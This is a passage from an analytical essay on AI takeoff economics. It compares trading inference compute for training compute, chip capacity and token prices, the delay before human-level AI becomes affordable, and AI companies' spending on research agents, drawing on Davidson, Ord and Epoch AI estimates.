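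Today's chips give a rough check on the lower rows. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that does about 2e15 low-precision operations per second. Together they could run about 3 million AGIs at 1e16 FLOP per second each. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled every 2.5 years since 2020, as Davidson cautiously assumes, they could run five or six times as many. Even with that gain, the chips would do the work of fewer than 20,000 people if all the work took 1,000 times more inference.

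### Ord on the first human-level systems

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a much nearer future, in which pre-trained models stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly, and developers get most new capabilities by using more inference on each request. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the number of copies at "millions". Ord points out that if each request takes 100 times more inference, the developer can handle only 1% as many requests on the day the model is ready.

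The shortage could also make AI systems slower. Amodei thought they worked 10 to 100 times faster than people. If a job that takes a person one day required 1,000 times more reasoning, and each step depended on the last, the AI would take 10 to 100 days to do it. Running more copies would help only with work that can be divided among them.

Ord also expects the first human-level systems to be expensive, and they might cost more than people at first, because each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the cost of using them by up to ten times. He thinks the high cost would give policymakers a chance to see demonstrations, and researchers a chance to study the systems' safety, before the systems transformed society. It would also weaken a feedback loop in which a developer earns large profits from cheap AI workers and uses the money to buy chips for more of them.

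Ord and Davidson disagree less than it seems. Cutting the number of AGIs a hundredfold hardly matters if there would otherwise be 10 trillion, but it matters a great deal if there would be a few million. That number depends mainly on how much training AGI needs, and so on how soon it arrives. Ord adds that users can use 1,000 times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every request. The column for the hardest tenth of work is therefore more realistic than the column for all work.

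The shortage would ease as developers installed more chips. Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, the year ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% interval for the growth in agent capacity was 4.2- to 5.1-fold. Epoch AI modelled agents that each keep 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and process about 1,000 new tokens per request.

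Capacity would take four and a half years to grow 1,000-fold at a rate of 4.6-fold a year, and just over seven years at 2.6-fold. If better algorithms also cut the compute per task about threefold a year, roughly as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the four and a half years would fall to a little over two and a half.

Growth will probably slow, though. Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the modelled agent capacity of an H200, but the GB300's successor, the VR200, will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. In a test with an open model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the modelled throughput.

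Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest generation of chips could have produced between 500 million tokens a second, for agents that read a lot of text, and 20 billion with a large open model. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, but concludes that the price of tokens from the largest models would probably rise while most users moved to smaller ones. The hardest tasks are the most likely to need the largest models.

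### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose a developer stops 2 OOMs short of the training run that AGI needs and makes up the difference with 1.5 OOMs of inference for each missing OOM of training. Each task then takes 1,000 times (3 OOMs) as much inference as it would with the fully trained model. If that model would have cost 3% of the human price, as agents did on the median solved task near METR's horizons, the smaller model costs 30 times the human price. If inference prices fall tenfold a year, the smaller model matches the human price in about 1.5 years. If they fall fivefold a year, it takes about 2.1 years.

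In general, the delay in years is

T = (g × c + log₁₀ r) / log₁₀ f

where g is the number of OOMs of training that inference replaces, c is the OOMs of inference needed for each one, r is the cost ratio with the fully trained model, and f is the factor by which prices fall each year. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Cost at first, relative to a person | Delay if prices fall tenfold a year | Delay if prices fall fivefold a year |
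|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, c = 1.5, r = 3% | 30 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| g = 1 | about equal | none | none |
| g = 3 | 950 times | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
| c = 1 | 3 times | 0.5 years | 0.7 years |
| c = 2 | 300 times | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| r = 0.3% | 3 times | 0.5 years | 0.7 years |
| r = 23%, as in the Bun translation | 230 times | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |

Of the inputs in the table, the amount of training that inference replaces matters most. Raising it from 1 OOM to 3 adds at least three years, because each OOM multiplies the cost by about 30. The exchange rate between inference and training matters second most. A range of 1 to 2 is realistic because, according to Ord, citing Villalobos and Atkinson, ten times more inference can improve a model as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training.

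Prices matter less if they keep falling as fast as they have on benchmarks. At Emberson and Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year, the delay in the first row would be 1.3 years. At the 1.7-fold a year that Zhu found for token prices alone, it would be 6.4 years, longer than any delay in the table. A chip shortage could slow the fall in prices for the largest models toward that lower rate.

However, if the fully trained model costs 3% of the human price, the delay can't last much longer than developers need for the full training run. At half an OOM a year, the last 2 OOMs take four years, so even at Zhu's rate the task becomes affordable after four years, not 6.4. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, which crosses all 4 OOMs in about five years, the last 2 would take at most 2.5 years. On that schedule, the trade makes the task possible up to 2.5 years earlier but affordable only 0.4 to 1 year earlier.

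If the hardest tasks need a lot of inference no matter how well a developer trains the model, as near-perfect play in Hex did, then r is large from the start and this limit doesn't apply.

The trade also leaves fewer chips to run the model on. If all work takes 1,000 times more inference, the world's chips could do the work of only 100 million people at the time of a 1e34 run, compared with 10 billion at the time of a 1e36 run.

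### Whether the gap gets narrower

If inference can replace the last 2 OOMs of training, AI trained with 1e34 effective FLOP can do every task at some price, and Davidson's gap shrinks from 4 OOMs to 2. Counting a task only once it becomes affordable adds 1.5 to 2.1 years in the illustration. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, that delay adds 0.7 to 1 OOM, which makes the gap about 3 OOMs rather than 2.

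But developers can make the same trade at the lower end. At r = 3%, inference can replace 1 OOM of training with no delay, because the cost only rises to about the human price. The training run needed for AI that does 20% of tasks would then fall from 1e32 to 1e31, and the run needed for AI that does all of them would fall from 1e36 to 1e35. The gap would still be 4 OOMs, and both milestones would come about two years earlier.

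The gap narrows only if inference replaces training better on the hardest tasks than on easier ones. The experiments suggest the opposite, since Snell and colleagues found that extra training was the better use of compute on the most challenging problems. People also find it harder to check answers to hard questions. If inference could replace training on the first 20% of tasks but not on the last few, only the earlier milestone would move, and the gap would widen to 5 OOMs.

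Davidson's own results fit this. Including the trade brings full automation forward by about five years, but he ranked the limit on the trade only seventh among the inputs that affect how long the transition takes.

One reviewer of his study thought he should give the trade more weight. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the trade was switched off in the model at the time, although the results were very sensitive to it. The reviewer had analysed one theoretical model in which the trade reached its limit after about 3 OOMs. The illustration also stops there, at g = 3.

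The reviewer also rejected some of Davidson's evidence for the gap itself. Differences in brain size among people might give a minimum for the gap, since all human brains have a similar design and AI can be excellent at one task and useless at another. The reviewer argued against averaging several minimums, because the true gap must be at least as large as the largest of them. Davidson's estimates from language models and from the length of training tasks were around 5 OOMs or more. At half an OOM a year, a gap of 5 OOMs would take two years longer to cross than a gap of 4.

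On the other hand, the reviewer would not have been shocked if some new way of using chain of thought made AI good enough within a few years. The reviewer thinks measures of algorithmic efficiency can't capture that kind of advance. Reasoning models have since strengthened this point, because much of their improvement comes from using more inference, which effective training compute doesn't count.

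### Work worth more than its wage

AI companies have the clearest reason to pay more than the human wage for inference, because a company that improves its models sooner may earn much more than it saves on salaries. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agents a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October the median was $2,400 a day, and the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000. METR assumed a wage of $150 an hour for skilled machine-learning work, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents therefore cost about twice as much as a skilled person, though OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

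iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that daily agent use per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work. If the higher figure describes the median researcher in October, that spending comes to roughly $50 per hour of agent time. This isn't the cost per hour of human work replaced, because the agents completed only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

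In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said a team would give up 40% of its members to keep its agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what managers would do, but they suggest researchers would want the agents even at a considerably higher price.

An AI company could therefore automate some research even at many times the human price. Suppose 30,000 people work on the most advanced AI software and each costs $300,000 a year, for a total of $9 billion. If AI did the hardest tenth of their work at 30 times the human price, it would cost $27 billion a year. That is a huge sum, but the industry could conceivably pay it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure alone at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

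The rest of the economy could not do the same. By Davidson's rough figure, people earn about $50 trillion a year, so the hardest tenth of all work is worth about $5 trillion. Having AI do that work at 30 times the price would cost $150 trillion a year, more than the world produces. People would keep doing nearly all of it until the price fell.

Automating research early would help bring the price down. In Davidson's best-guess model, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human researchers alone and about five when AI takes over more and more of the work. If each AI researcher needs a lot of compute, companies can run fewer of them and the speed-up will be smaller. AI researchers also use chips that could run experiments, and Davidson treats a shortage of compute for experiments as a limit on software progress. He assumes that at most about 20% of the world's compute will run AIs that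 do software research. On today's chips, 20% would run about 600,000 AGIs with 2020 algorithms, but if all the research took 1,000 times more inference, the same compute would do the work of only 600 people.

Money may not be enough to automate every part of research, either. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. Staff told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people. If agents can't choose which ideas to pursue, however much is spent on running them, automating the last parts of AI research will require better models, as it will for other work.

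People's pay may also change before AI reaches the last tasks. In one of Davidson's examples, AI automates half of all tasks and people move into the other half. Output doubles even if AI only matches what people used to produce. People do half the tasks and earn about half of the doubled output, so their pay stays the same. If there are far more AIs than there were workers, output could rise up to eightfold, and most of the extra value would go to the scarce tasks that only people can do.

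Davidson guesses that a shortage of machines and buildings would limit the rise in output to about sixfold even if AI did all cognitive work. If pay for the remaining tasks also rose sixfold, companies would pay six times more for an AI that could do them. With prices falling tenfold a year, that would shorten the delay by about nine months.
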